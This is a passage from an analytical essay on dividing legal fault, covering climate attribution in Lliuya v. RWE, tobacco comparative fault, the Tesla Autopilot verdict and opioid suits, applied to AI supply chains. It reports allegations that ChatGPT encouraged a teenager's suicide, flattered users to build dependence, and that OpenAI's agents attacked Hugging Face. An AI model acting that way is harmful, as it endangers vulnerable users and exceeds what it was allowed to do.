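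The claim failed on the first of those points. According to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025), the two court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood wave reaching the house within 30 years at 1%. They expected at most 20 centimetres of water, too little to damage the structure. Lliuya's expert put the chance at 10% or even 20%, objecting that the court's experts had taken too little account of thawing permafrost, which weakens the rock above the lake. The court followed its own experts and dismissed the appeal on 28 May 2025.

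The judges accepted much of Lliuya's legal argument. According to Climate Case Chart's *Luciano Lliuya v. RWE AG*, they held that a major emitter can in principle have to pay in proportion to its share of global emissions, and that the distance between Germany and Peru does not defeat a claim. Klein (2025) reports that they rejected other objections. They found that the parent company is responsible for its subsidiaries' emissions, that companies could have foreseen the consequences of burning fossil fuels from 1965 onwards, and that scientists can calculate the effect of a given amount of CO2. They also held that RWE could not avoid liability by arguing that it met a public need for electricity under state permits.

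Both sides claimed success. Germanwatch (2025) describes the Hamm court as the first to find that large emitters can be liable for climate damage across borders. In *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025), RWE stresses that the judges saw no reason to investigate whether its emissions had caused the danger. The court accepted that Lliuya's allegations, if true, would support a claim, but it never tested his figure for RWE's contribution, so no company has had to defend its attribution share against opposing experts in that court. Earlier the same month, Insurance Journal reported in *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) that no climate suit in the world had yet resulted in liability damages.

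### Share times cost

The sum at stake in *Lliuya v. RWE* was about €17,000. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* gives the formula as RWE's share of emissions multiplied by the cost of protection. It pairs the €17,000 with a share of 0.38%, but the judgment of the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025) shows that Lliuya claimed 0.47% until reducing the figure in March 2025. Dividing €17,000 by 0.47% gives a total protection cost of about €3.6 million.

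RWE disputed both the percentage and what it was a percentage of. It pointed out that the figure covered only industrial CO2. *Klimaklage gegen RWE*, a briefing by the German parliament's research service, puts RWE's share of all CO2 emissions at 0.24%. RWE also argued that its share should apply only to the water that human-caused melting had added to the lake. By the same reasoning, if warming had tripled the flood risk, it would be responsible for two-thirds of that risk, and RWE could owe a share of only that part.

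| Assumption | Calculation | RWE would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Share first claimed | €3.6 million × 0.47% | €16,900 |
| Share claimed from March 2025 | €3.6 million × 0.38% | €13,700 |
| Share of all CO2 | €3.6 million × 0.24% | €8,600 |
| Warming tripled the flood risk | €3.6 million × 2/3 × 0.38% | €9,100 |

Every figure in the last column is small compared with the cost of establishing it in court. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* puts the court and expert costs at about €800,000, or 47 times the sum claimed. RWE argued that the case was too trivial to hear. Spread over some 50,000 residents of Huaraz, the €3.6 million for protection comes to €72 each, of which RWE's 0.47% would be 34 cents. The judges rejected this argument because nobody yet knew what the protection would cost in the end. Still, a victim who has to sue each contributor separately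 for its share will rarely find it worthwhile, which is a good reason to bring such claims for a whole city or state.

### Three parties, one tonne

Heede assigned each tonne of CO2 to the producer of the fuel, but he could have assigned it to someone else. When a mining company digs up coal, a power company burns it and a household uses the electricity, that particular tonne would not have been emitted without each of their actions. If all three are assigned the whole tonne, the shares add up to 300%.

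Lliuya's claim mixed two of these methods. He complained about RWE's power stations, but took his percentage from accounts that assign emissions to the fuel's producer. RWE mines much of the coal it burns, so the two counts overlap but may differ. A carmaker has also been sued. Greenpeace (2025) reports that in February 2023 a court in Detmold dismissed a claim over Volkswagen's CO2 emissions, and that the claimant appealed to the court in Hamm that heard Lliuya's case. The emissions from a Volkswagen's petrol are already counted against an oil company, and arguably against the driver too.

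A total above 100% is harmless if the only question is who helped to cause something. A fire needs both a match and fuel, and would not have happened if either had been missing. But a victim who lost $100 should not collect $300, so anyone who uses attribution shares to divide a bill has to choose one point in the chain or agree how to split each tonne between several.

Quilcaille and colleagues allocate emissions to producers, and describe this as a modelling choice that leaves room for others, such as allocating them by country or by individual. Their 180 producers account for 57% of all human CO2 emissions since 1850, so their combined shares cannot exceed 100%. Producers are a practical choice because they are few and have records, and they also profited from the fuel. But a power company has more control than a coal producer over how efficiently the coal is burned, and a household has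 some control over how much electricity it uses. Choosing producers therefore already involves a view about who should be held responsible for the emissions.

### Does a tiny contribution matter?

The Essen court's reasoning is a version of the familiar moral excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended this excuse for individuals in *It's Not My Fault*, a 2005 essay about driving a fuel-hungry car for fun on a Sunday afternoon. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that will flood anyway. He therefore finds nothing wrong with the drive in itself, though he thinks citizens should press their governments to act.

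Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known reply. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of any one press, but the presses together cause agony. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if its own effect is not noticeable. This explains why RWE cannot excuse itself by pointing to all the other emitters, but not how much RWE owes, because the Sunday driver belongs to the same set.

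Parfit also warned against using shares to decide what to do. Suppose four people can rescue a hundred trapped miners by standing together on a platform. One of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, and a fifth person is ready to take the empty place. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share, staying saves 25 people and leaving saves 10. But leaving is better, because then all 110 survive. Similarly, an oil company's share of emissions may be a reasonable basis for dividing a bill, but it does not show how much warming the world would have avoided had the company shut down, since competitors might have pumped more oil. Callahan and Mankin's method removes the company's emissions and holds everything else constant, so it does not model that response. However, as Thompson argued about officials, if being replaceable excuses one contributor, it excuses all of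 them.

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argues that small acts matter even if only consequences count. Imagine that a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, so only one in 25 purchases triggers a new order. A customer who does not know which purchase it will be has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to die, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one death. Floods can work the same way. The lake may overflow at a certain level, and each contributor to the water has a small chance of adding the amount that makes it overflow. If so, multiplying a contributor's share by the cost gives a rough estimate of the expected harm.

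Julia Nefsky disagrees that every such harm must have a decisive step. Pain, for example, may get worse without any single step at which it becomes noticeably worse. In that case, we can't work out a step's expected harm by multiplying a small chance by a large effect. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) she argues that an act can still contribute in a way that matters. Roughly, it does so if, at the time of the act, the outcome might still depend on how many people act that way. On her view, a company that emitted while the world could still have avoided dangerous warming contributed to it, even if nobody can identify a tonne of emissions that made the difference.

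For large emitters, the physics makes much of this debate unnecessary. Callahan and Mankin found that losses from extreme heat rise almost in a straight line with emissions, by about $834 billion for each percentage point of the historical total. RWE argued that the lake's natural daily swings were sometimes larger than the company's whole alleged contribution, but a steady addition makes every peak slightly higher. Lliuya asked the better question of whether the danger would be smaller without RWE's emissions, while the Essen court asked whether it would disappear.

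The Sunday drive also appears to do some harm, based on the same figures. Humanity had emitted roughly 2,400 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2020, so $834 billion for each percentage point is about $35 a tonne. Burning ten litres of petrol releases about 23 kilograms, so the drive's share of the losses is about 80 cents. This is a crude average, but it is consistent with the Hamm court's distinction between RWE and private individuals. Courts should not hear claims for 80 cents, but they can refuse them while accepting that the drive does some harm. The judges did not say where the threshold for liability lies between one driver's emissions and 0.38% of industrial emissions, so smaller companies still cannot tell whether they could be liable.

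### What carries over to AI

Callahan and Mankin's method cannot divide the blame for a single harm in an AI supply chain. In the pharmacy case, the customer would have received the right dose if the developer had fixed the error. If the chain had kept the pharmacist's check, or the customer had asked a pharmacist, somebody would have caught the wrong dose. The same holds for the regulator if a review would have found the error. Removing any one of the four failures removes the whole $1 million loss, so the method attributes 100% of it to each party, for a total of 400%. This happens because the four failures had to coincide to cause the loss, whereas emissions from different companies add up. The method shows that all four parties were causes, but it cannot produce the assumed division of 40%, 35%, 10% and 15%, which rests on fault.

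AI harms are easier to trace than climate harms in one respect, because firms can save the conversations. Nobody can follow a molecule of CO2 from a German chimney to a Peruvian glacier, but a log can show which version of the model answered, what dose it gave and whether the customer saw a warning. If the firm kept both the log and the original model, investigators can also rerun the customer's question. If the original model gives the wrong dose in 400 of 1,000 attempts and a corrected version does so in only 2, the defect almost certainly caused the wrong answer. But if a person harms themselves after months of talking to a chatbot, the log shows what the chatbot wrote, and investigators have no comparable way to test what the person would have done without it.

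Measuring harm across a population requires a comparison with similar people who were not exposed. Suppose a million people use companion chatbots and 300 in every 100,000 develop severe depression in a year, against 200 in every 100,000 similar people who do not use them. The chatbots account for 1,000 extra cases, a third of all cases among users. On these figures, no individual user could show that a chatbot was more likely than not the cause, because the chance is only one in three. But a state suing over the effect on public health could still have strong evidence. Lawyers call the question about the individual specific causation and the question about the population general causation, and evidence that answers one may be of little help with the other.

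Finding similar people to compare is hard. Lonely people may be more likely to choose a companion chatbot, which would make the product look harmful even if it did nothing. As use spreads, the people without access become fewer and less typical. Climate scientists have to simulate a planet for comparison, but AI companies can run real experiments by giving a new feature to a random half of their users. They already test products this way, so a regulator could reasonably require them to measure harms as well as clicks.

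Even with a sound comparison, dividing the extra cases by volume, much as market-share liability divides damages by sales, could give the wrong shares. The table shows how this could happen with three invented chatbots.

| Product | Users | Extra cases per 100,000 users | Extra cases | Share by users | Share by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600,000 | 50 | 300 | 60% | 30% |
| B | 300,000 | 200 | 600 | 30% | 60% |
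| C | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% |

Dividing blame by number of users would charge A for twice the harm it did and B for half of what it did. A tonne of CO2 warms the planet equally whoever emits it, but an hour with one chatbot can be far more dangerous than an hour with another. Charging by volume would also remove B's reason to make its product safer.

Measuring each company's part by its share of the total, as with emissions, makes more sense where the contributions are nearly interchangeable and mix before they do harm. Suppose several companies' models generate millions of fake product reviews, and shoppers stop trusting reviews. No shopper can trace the loss to one fake, each fake does about the same damage, and the damage grows with the total. If the companies keep records of what their models produced, or mark the output so that others can count it, each company's fraction of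 the fakes is a sensible first estimate of its part. The estimate would still need a start date, such as the day a company learned what its customers were doing.

Even then, the counting problem returns within a single product. If product B runs on another company's model, its 600 extra cases count against both the developer and the deployer. Comparing B's harm with that of A and C doesn't show how to split those cases between the two firms, since every conversation passed through both.

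## Weighing the user's part: cigarettes, driver assistance and chatbots

Attribution shares can divide a harm among suppliers, but they leave out the customer, whose conduct is usually a company's first defence. For decades cigarette makers told juries that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it. In 1988 the family of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who had died of lung cancer, became the first to win damages from a cigarette maker at trial, but the jury put 80% of the fault on her. State law gave nothing to a victim who was more than half at fault, so the family lost its claim that the company had failed to warn her. Her husband got $400,000 on a different ground, and a higher court later set that award aside.

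Cigarette makers argue that smokers knew the danger and could have stopped. Evidence from inside the industry damaged the claim that smokers knew. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe it was. In Canada, according to a press release carried by CNW (2019), five appeal judges confirmed that the manufacturers had created a false scientific controversy in bad faith. A company that works to make people doubt a danger cannot fairly claim that they made an informed choice.

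Nicotine addiction weakened the second claim. A smoker who learns the truth after years of daily smoking is less free to act on it, and blame normally requires both knowledge and freedom. Addiction does not remove that freedom completely, since many people quit. Courts therefore had to decide how much fault to assign to the smoker, and those in Quebec and Florida did so in very different ways.

### One cut-off date for everybody

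Two groups of Quebec smokers sued Canada's three big cigarette makers in 1998. Members of one group had lung cancer, throat cancer or emphysema, and members of the other, nearly a million people, were dependent on nicotine. The companies argued that the smokers had to prove they would never have started or continued without the companies' wrongdoing. In *Létourneau v. JTI-MacDonald Corp* (2015), Judge Brian Riordan of the Quebec Superior Court required only that the wrongdoing was one of the factors that led people to smoke. He presumed that it was, because clear warnings would have had some effect on any rational person, and the companies failed to rebut the presumption. Other causes, such as peer pressure, might reduce the companies' liability but could not end it.

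Quebec's Civil Code requires judges to divide liability according to how serious each party's fault was, including the victim's. Riordan found that the public knew, or should have known, by 1 January 1980 that smoking causes these diseases, and that dependence takes about four years to develop. People who started in 1976 or later were therefore not yet dependent when the danger became known, and could have quit without unreasonable difficulty. He held those who kept smoking 20% at fault and the companies 80%. He put no fault on people who had started before 1976, even if they smoked for decades afterwards.

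He used later dates for the harm of dependence itself, because the public learned later that cigarettes were addictive. The knowledge date was 1 March 1996, and the 20% applied to people who started smoking in or after March 1992.

The smokers' lawyers had argued that no smoker should bear any of the blame, because the companies had set a trap and invited children into it. JTI-Macdonald, one of the companies, had argued that it owed nothing, because people who choose a risky activity accept the risks they know about. Riordan replied that accepting a risk shifts the whole loss only if the other side is free of fault. Under the Code, a victim's knowledge was a complete defence to one of the companies' four faults, the failure to warn of a dangerous product, but not to the other three. Riordan attributed the smokers' fault to stupidity, often teenage, and the companies' to "ruthless disregard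 for the health of their customers". He set the companies' share at 80% and the smokers' at 20% by comparing these faults, without a formula.

In 2019 the Quebec Court of Appeal kept the division. Its order sets these payments for each person, in Canadian dollars and before interest:

| Disease | Started smoking before 1976 | Started in 1976 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Lung or throat cancer | $100,000 | $80,000 |
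| Emphysema | $30,000 | $24,000 |

A rule based on dates is predictable and easy to apply, and no court could have held a separate trial for each of tens of thousands of patients. Riordan admitted that the rule was rough. Some long-term smokers can quit fairly easily and might deserve part of the blame, but he had no way to identify them. The rule also ignores age, so someone who started at 13 in 1985 loses a fifth of the award, while someone who started at 30 in 1975 loses nothing.

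The companies sought protection from their creditors within weeks of the appeal ruling, which left them owing almost C$17 billion with interest. In March 2025 an Ontario judge approved a settlement plan worth C$32.5 billion. Most of it goes to provincial governments for the cost of treating smokers, and a little over C$4 billion goes to the Quebec patients and their heirs. The companies will pay much of the settlement out of future profits, so future smokers will help to fund it.

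### A separate jury for every smoker

In *Engle*, a class action that Florida smokers filed in 1994, a jury found that cigarettes were defective and that their makers had been negligent and had conspired to hide the risks. It awarded $145 billion in punitive damages. In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court threw out that award and broke up the class, partly because each smoker's fault had to be decided separately. It let the findings against the companies stand, so each later jury has only had to decide whether addiction caused that smoker's illness, how large the loss was, and how to divide the fault.

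The share of blame that juries assign to smokers varies widely. In Nathan Cohen's case, the jury split the blame equally among him, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds (Claims Journal, 2010). Another jury put 70% on Reynolds and 30% on the smoker, and awarded $21 million (Tobacco Reporter, 2024). Two verdicts from 2026 went heavily against the smoker, according to *$350K Verdict in Tobacco Trial Against RJR Likely to Be Slashed* and *Jury Hands Down $220K Verdict in Tobacco Trial Over Smoker's Death* (Crisco, 2026).

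| Smoker | Smoker's share of fault | Compensation set by the jury | Amount left after the smoker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Schoeff | 25% | $10.5 million | $10.5 million (no reduction) |
| Nathan Cohen | 33% | $10 million | About $6.7 million |
| Wanette Smith | 45% | $600,000 | $600,000 (no reduction) |
| Ralph Palmieri | 80% | $350,000 | $70,000 (expected) |
| Dale Stevens | 85% | $220,000 | $33,000 (expected) |

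A handful of verdicts out of thousands can show how widely the smoker's share of fault varies, but not the average. Palmieri, born in 1924, and Stevens, who died in 2011 at 63, both started smoking as teenagers. Under Riordan's rule neither would have borne any fault, because both were smoking long before 1976. The Florida juries accepted that each was addicted, which their families had to prove, but still assigned them 80% and 85% of the fault.

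The difference comes partly from what the juries heard. Stevens's lawyer described repeated failed attempts to quit, and Reynolds's lawyer replied that Stevens's daughter could not remember any before 1995, when doctors first found cancer. Palmieri's lawyers suggested he bear up to 10% of the blame, and Reynolds told the jury that news of the dangers had been widespread for decades before he tried to stop. Juries in individual trials can consider how hard somebody tried to quit, which Riordan's dates cannot reflect. But they can also treat a weak effort as proof of free choice, when it may be a symptom of the addiction.

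No reduction appears for Schoeff or Smith because their juries found deliberate deception. Schoeff's jury found that he had relied on statements in which Reynolds hid important facts, and that this helped to cause his death. The trial judge still deducted his 25% share of the blame, leaving $7,875,000, but the Florida Supreme Court restored the full sum in *Schoeff v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (Quince, 2017). Florida's statute on shared fault does not apply to "any action based upon an intentional tort", meaning a deliberate wrong. Reynolds argued that the case was essentially about negligence. The court answered that the negligence and the deception had led to the same death and the same loss, so any reduction would also shrink the compensation for the deception. According to FindLaw, a federal appeals court followed this ruling in Smith's case.

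The rule makes moral sense, since a liar should not owe less just because the victim believed the lie. It also means that a single finding can greatly change the award. If Stevens's jury had found that she relied on deliberate concealment and that this helped to kill her, her family could have expected $220,000 instead of $33,000. The lower appeal court in Schoeff's case had also worried that jurors who think their percentages will reduce the award may set a higher total to make up for it, which the victim then collects in full.

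### Four tests for a user's share

These cases suggest asking what a user knew, how free they were to stop, how old they were, and whether the company had misled them.

Knowledge has to concern the particular danger. Riordan used 1980 for disease and 1996 for dependence because the public learned about them at different times. Most people who use chatbots have seen a notice that the answers may be wrong, so a user who copies a legal citation without checking it has a poor excuse. But users can't learn from that notice that months of conversation might deepen a delusion or a depression. A developer that knew from its own tests which questions the model got wrong also had more reason for caution than a user who saw only a general warning.

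Dependence matters because it limits a person's ability to act on a warning. Nobody has a figure like Riordan's four years for chatbots, and users probably vary a great deal. Some people also depend on a product without craving it. An employee whose firm requires a certain AI tool can know about its errors and still have no practical way to avoid using the tool.

Many smokers started in their teens, but their youth did surprisingly little to reduce their share of the blame. The usual justification is that they kept smoking as adults, when they could judge the risk for themselves. That reasoning doesn't work for a product that can harm a child within months. American courts generally compare a child's behaviour with that of a reasonable child of the same age, so a 14-year-old who trusts a chatbot too much may not have been careless.

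When blame is divided, a company's deception cancels out the user's knowledge of the risk. In Florida, it also prevents any reduction in damages for the user's own fault, but only if the user relied on what the company said or left out. Someone who read a promise of safety can show reliance more easily than someone who never looked at the company's statements.

### The driver who dropped his phone

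In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which assists with steering and speed but needs an attentive driver. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was injured.

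In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Florida applies several liability, so Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation. It owed $23.1 million of Angulo's $70 million loss and $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, a total of $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

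Neither victim had done anything wrong. If McGee had been injured instead, he would have recovered no damages in most states under the same percentages, because he was more than half at fault. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, so a split like this one would usually protect the company.

Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause. In a motion filed after the verdict, Tesla's lawyers (Tesla, 2025) point out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that he had neither read nor followed the warnings. They say no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The victims' experts faulted Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, doing too little to check that they were watching, and not making the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. According to Marquette Law School, critics have long considered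 the name "Autopilot" misleading.

Tesla has a point about causation. A driver who was pressing the accelerator while feeling around on the floor might have crashed in any car, and the experts could not prove that a stricter system would have changed what he did. Its argument about misuse is weaker. Florida's test of a defective design covers any reasonably foreseeable use, and Tesla wrote in its motion that a safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers. If Tesla could predict that, it could also have considered limiting where and how they used the feature.

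Business groups have supported Tesla's appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict will push manufacturers to drop new safety technology, and that firms should not have to warn people about obvious risks. The first concern is real, but a company can respond to this verdict by limiting a feature instead of removing it. The brief also cites a news article about why most consumers ignore warning labels. If most people do ignore them, designers should expect this, and ignoring a label is a weak reason to assign much of the fault to the user.

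The driver's share of the blame could also reduce punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation it owes, or about $128 million. The jury put the whole loss at roughly $129 million, so a cap based on that figure would be far above the $200 million award. On Tesla's reading, assigning more blame to the driver lowers the cap, regardless of the company's conduct. Riordan took the opposite view in Quebec and did not reduce punitive damages, because they do not depend on the victim's behavior. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, argues that a cap like the one Tesla wants would weaken the one mechanism that makes the company pay for overselling its systems.

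Judge Beth Bloom found that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case then went to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, where it was pending when the Chamber filed its brief in July 2026.

### Whom people blame, the human or the machine

Awad, Levine and colleagues had tested almost exactly this situation in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while it had a main driver and a second driver who could step in. The researchers varied which driver was a human and which a machine. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was human or machine. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers concluded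 that juries may react too weakly to faulty automation, and suggested that national rules would regulate it better.

Later experiments complicate that conclusion. In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. If an AI system had spotted the bleed, about 73% held the radiologist liable, against 50% if the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. People therefore blame the human less when the AI makes the same mistake.

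Julian De Freitas and colleagues found a bias in the other direction the same year. In three experiments, they described accidents to nearly 6,000 people in which an automated car had done nothing wrong. Participants still held its maker more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position, because they found it easy to imagine the automated car avoiding the crash. The mock jurors Nguyen and colleagues surveyed in 2026 also readily blamed the machine, until they learned that it could not bear legal fault.

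People seem to blame whoever they can most easily picture acting differently, which is the driver when a distracted person is at the wheel and the company when nobody is. These findings come from reactions to short invented stories, whereas real jurors hear weeks of evidence. The jurors in Benavides heard about earlier crashes and Tesla's marketing. Like Awad's participants, they put most of the fault on the human, but they also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla.

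In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people in automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame to protect the technology as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when automated systems failed or confused them. A later prosecution fits her argument. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but charged the safety operator, who had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash.

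The experiments support Elish where a human and a machine both make mistakes, but not where the human has no part in running the system. A high percentage for the human does not prove unfairness. McGee had his foot on the pedal and could have stopped the car at any moment before he looked down, so 67% is hard to call a crumple zone. A radiologist who has a few seconds per scan and whose supervisor expects agreement with the software is much closer to what Elish described. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know how long the person had to step in, what they could see, and whether anyone had trained them and given them time to disagree.

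### A child's use of social media

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided a case brought by Kaley, who was 20 by the time of the trial. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her suit blamed design features such as automatic scrolling. According to Good Morning America (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% ($4.2 million) and YouTube 30% ($1.8 million). Those payments add up to the whole award, so it was not reduced for Kaley's own conduct.

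That is far from the 85% assigned to Dale Stevens, who had also started young. The questions put to the jurors help explain the difference. On the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), they answered yes when asked whether YouTube knew, or should have known, that its service would probably endanger minors who used it in foreseeable ways. That question directs attention to what the company could expect of children, whereas the smokers' juries heard mostly about what adults did over several decades.

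Google disputed the verdict, arguing that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site, as Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported. In June the trial judge refused to overturn it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and Fortune (2026) reports that YouTube followed less than a week later. Until a higher court rules, other courts do not have to follow the result.

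### OpenAI's argument that a user misused ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him, discussed methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note.

In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that his death resulted at least partly from his "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and barred using the service for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including a boy who had used ChatGPT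 the way OpenAI had programmed it to work. He also said the company had no explanation for what the chatbot told the boy in his last hours. The family alleges that OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm before he died.

Under the tests from the tobacco cases, OpenAI's weakest argument is the one based on its terms of service. A rule against under-18s using the product without permission shifts blame only if the company had some reason to think the rule worked, but OpenAI could expect teenagers to use a free and very popular chatbot. The rule against self-harm makes even less sense as a defense, because a person in a suicidal crisis is in no state to comply with it. The Los Angeles jurors were asked about foreseeable use, and both kinds of use were foreseeable.

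The 100 referrals and the earlier suicidal thoughts are stronger points because they bear on whether OpenAI took care and whether the chatbot caused the death, and neither depends on blaming a 16-year-old. The referrals would count for less if the family can prove that the chatbot offered encouragement in between, since a user who gets both messages has not had a clear warning. The earlier thoughts make specific causation harder to prove. Riordan's approach would help the family, because the company's fault need only be one of the factors. But OpenAI might still not bear the whole loss, because Riordan allowed other causes to reduce a company's liability.

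### Promises of safety

State governments have concentrated on what OpenAI said about its products. Florida sued in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) analyse in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The suits are separate, but the states use the same lawyers and long passages are identical. California's suit a month later instead concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

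The states' claims in the October suits are still allegations. The main one is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about products that were harmful. The states say it created a false impression of caution through its non-profit status, an unkept pledge of computing power for safety research, and an age rating of 12+ or 13+ for its app. Their examples of harm include help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. They also allege that OpenAI made its models flatter users and imitate human emotion to build dependence, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

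The states' approach largely avoids the argument over the user's share of the blame. If a company told parents that a product was safe and knew otherwise, the statement was misleading whether or not any teenager broke the rules. A state is also not a victim whose carelessness could reduce an award. In March 2026, the same month as the Los Angeles verdict, a jury awarded New Mexico $375 million in its suit against Meta over risks to children. Meta settled similar claims by state attorneys general that August.

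The age rating could matter in private suits as well, because a company that advertises an app as suitable for a 13-year-old will struggle to describe a 16-year-old's use of it as unauthorised. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, and its partners have filed more than a dozen private suits against OpenAI in California, where a court is handling many of them together.

Claims about assurances are also difficult because words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" are vague, and a court may treat them as opinion that nobody would take literally. OpenAI also publishes warnings and accounts of its models' failures, which make outright concealment harder to prove than it was against the cigarette makers, whose private memos contradicted their public statements. The strongest evidence for the states would be similar internal records. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints cite whistleblowers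 who say the company released new models without enough testing and should have known of the dangers.

### The customer's 10%

The same tests apply to the 10% assumed for the customer in the pharmacy case. The customer bears some fault, as an adult who was not dependent on the app and knew that it advised asking a pharmacist. But the smokers whom Riordan held 20% responsible were much more at fault, because they kept smoking for years when the public knew it could kill them. The customer trusted one answer from a pharmacy about its own goods, and did not know that the developer's tests had already shown the error. On that comparison, 10% is near the top of what a court could justify.

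The customer's 10% share of the blame reduces recovery on the $1 million loss by $100,000. In a state that still follows contributory negligence, it would bar recovery entirely, while under Florida's rule on deception it might not reduce it at all. Suppose the chain had removed the pharmacist's check but kept advertising that a pharmacist checked every answer. If the customer had read the advertisement and relied on it, and the chain had known it was false, the customer would recover the full $1 million on a claim for deliberate deception. It would be harder to accuse the developer of deceiving anyone, because it disclosed the error to the chain, though only in a technical annex, and told the customer nothing.

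## Dividing fault along a supply chain: opioids and AI

If the customer in the pharmacy case bears at most 10% of the fault, most of the rest lies with the developer and the pharmacy chain, and each can blame the other for the injury. American courts have heard the same dispute over opioid painkillers for years. By 2022, Dan Polster, a federal judge in Cleveland, was overseeing some 3,000 opioid lawsuits.

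### What each firm said about the others

A manufacturer makes and markets an opioid. A wholesale distributor buys it in bulk and ships it to pharmacies, a doctor writes a prescription, and a pharmacist fills it. Federal law requires distributors to watch for suspicious orders and pharmacies to check that prescriptions are legitimate.

Opioid manufacturers defended themselves by pointing to the regulator and the doctors. In a California trial that ended in 2021, they argued that the Food and Drug Administration had known the risks when it approved their drugs. Distributors said they only delivered the drugs. In a statement reproduced in Hachette Speakers Bureau's *The Distributors*, AmerisourceBergen says it does not prescribe drugs or "take any action to drive demand for them". The company, now called Cencora, told Legal Newsline that distributors walk "a legal and ethical tightrope" between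 supplying medicine and keeping it from the wrong people.

Pharmacies blamed both doctors and manufacturers. CVS Health (2021) said that doctors write the prescriptions and manufacturers make and market the drugs. Gillispie (2022) reports in *Judge says pharmacies owe 2 Ohio counties $650 million in opioids suit* that a lawyer for Walgreens told jurors that manufacturers had "tricked doctors into writing way too many pills". Being tricked by manufacturers is also the doctors' best excuse. Walmart also blamed "regulators asleep at the switch".

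Most of these statements are accurate. Distributors don't write prescriptions, and pharmacies didn't persuade doctors that opioids were safe. But a firm that correctly describes everyone else's failures may still have failed at its own job.

### Two Ohio counties and three pharmacy chains

Lake and Trumbull counties, east of Cleveland, accused pharmacies of creating a public nuisance by filling opioid prescriptions without proper checks. Rite Aid and Giant Eagle settled before trial for undisclosed sums. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart went to trial, and after six weeks a jury found all three liable on 23 November 2021.

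The counties' experts counted prescriptions with "red flags", or warning signs, and estimated that the chains had failed to handle about 90% of them properly. The counties did not try to trace particular prescriptions to the harm, and the chains objected to this. Polster held that a huge increase in supply, combined with lax controls, was enough for the jury to infer that each chain had been a substantial factor in the crisis (Goettsche 2023, *Cleaning up the Opioid Crisis*). Other contributors, including manufacturers, doctors and criminals, did not excuse the pharmacies.

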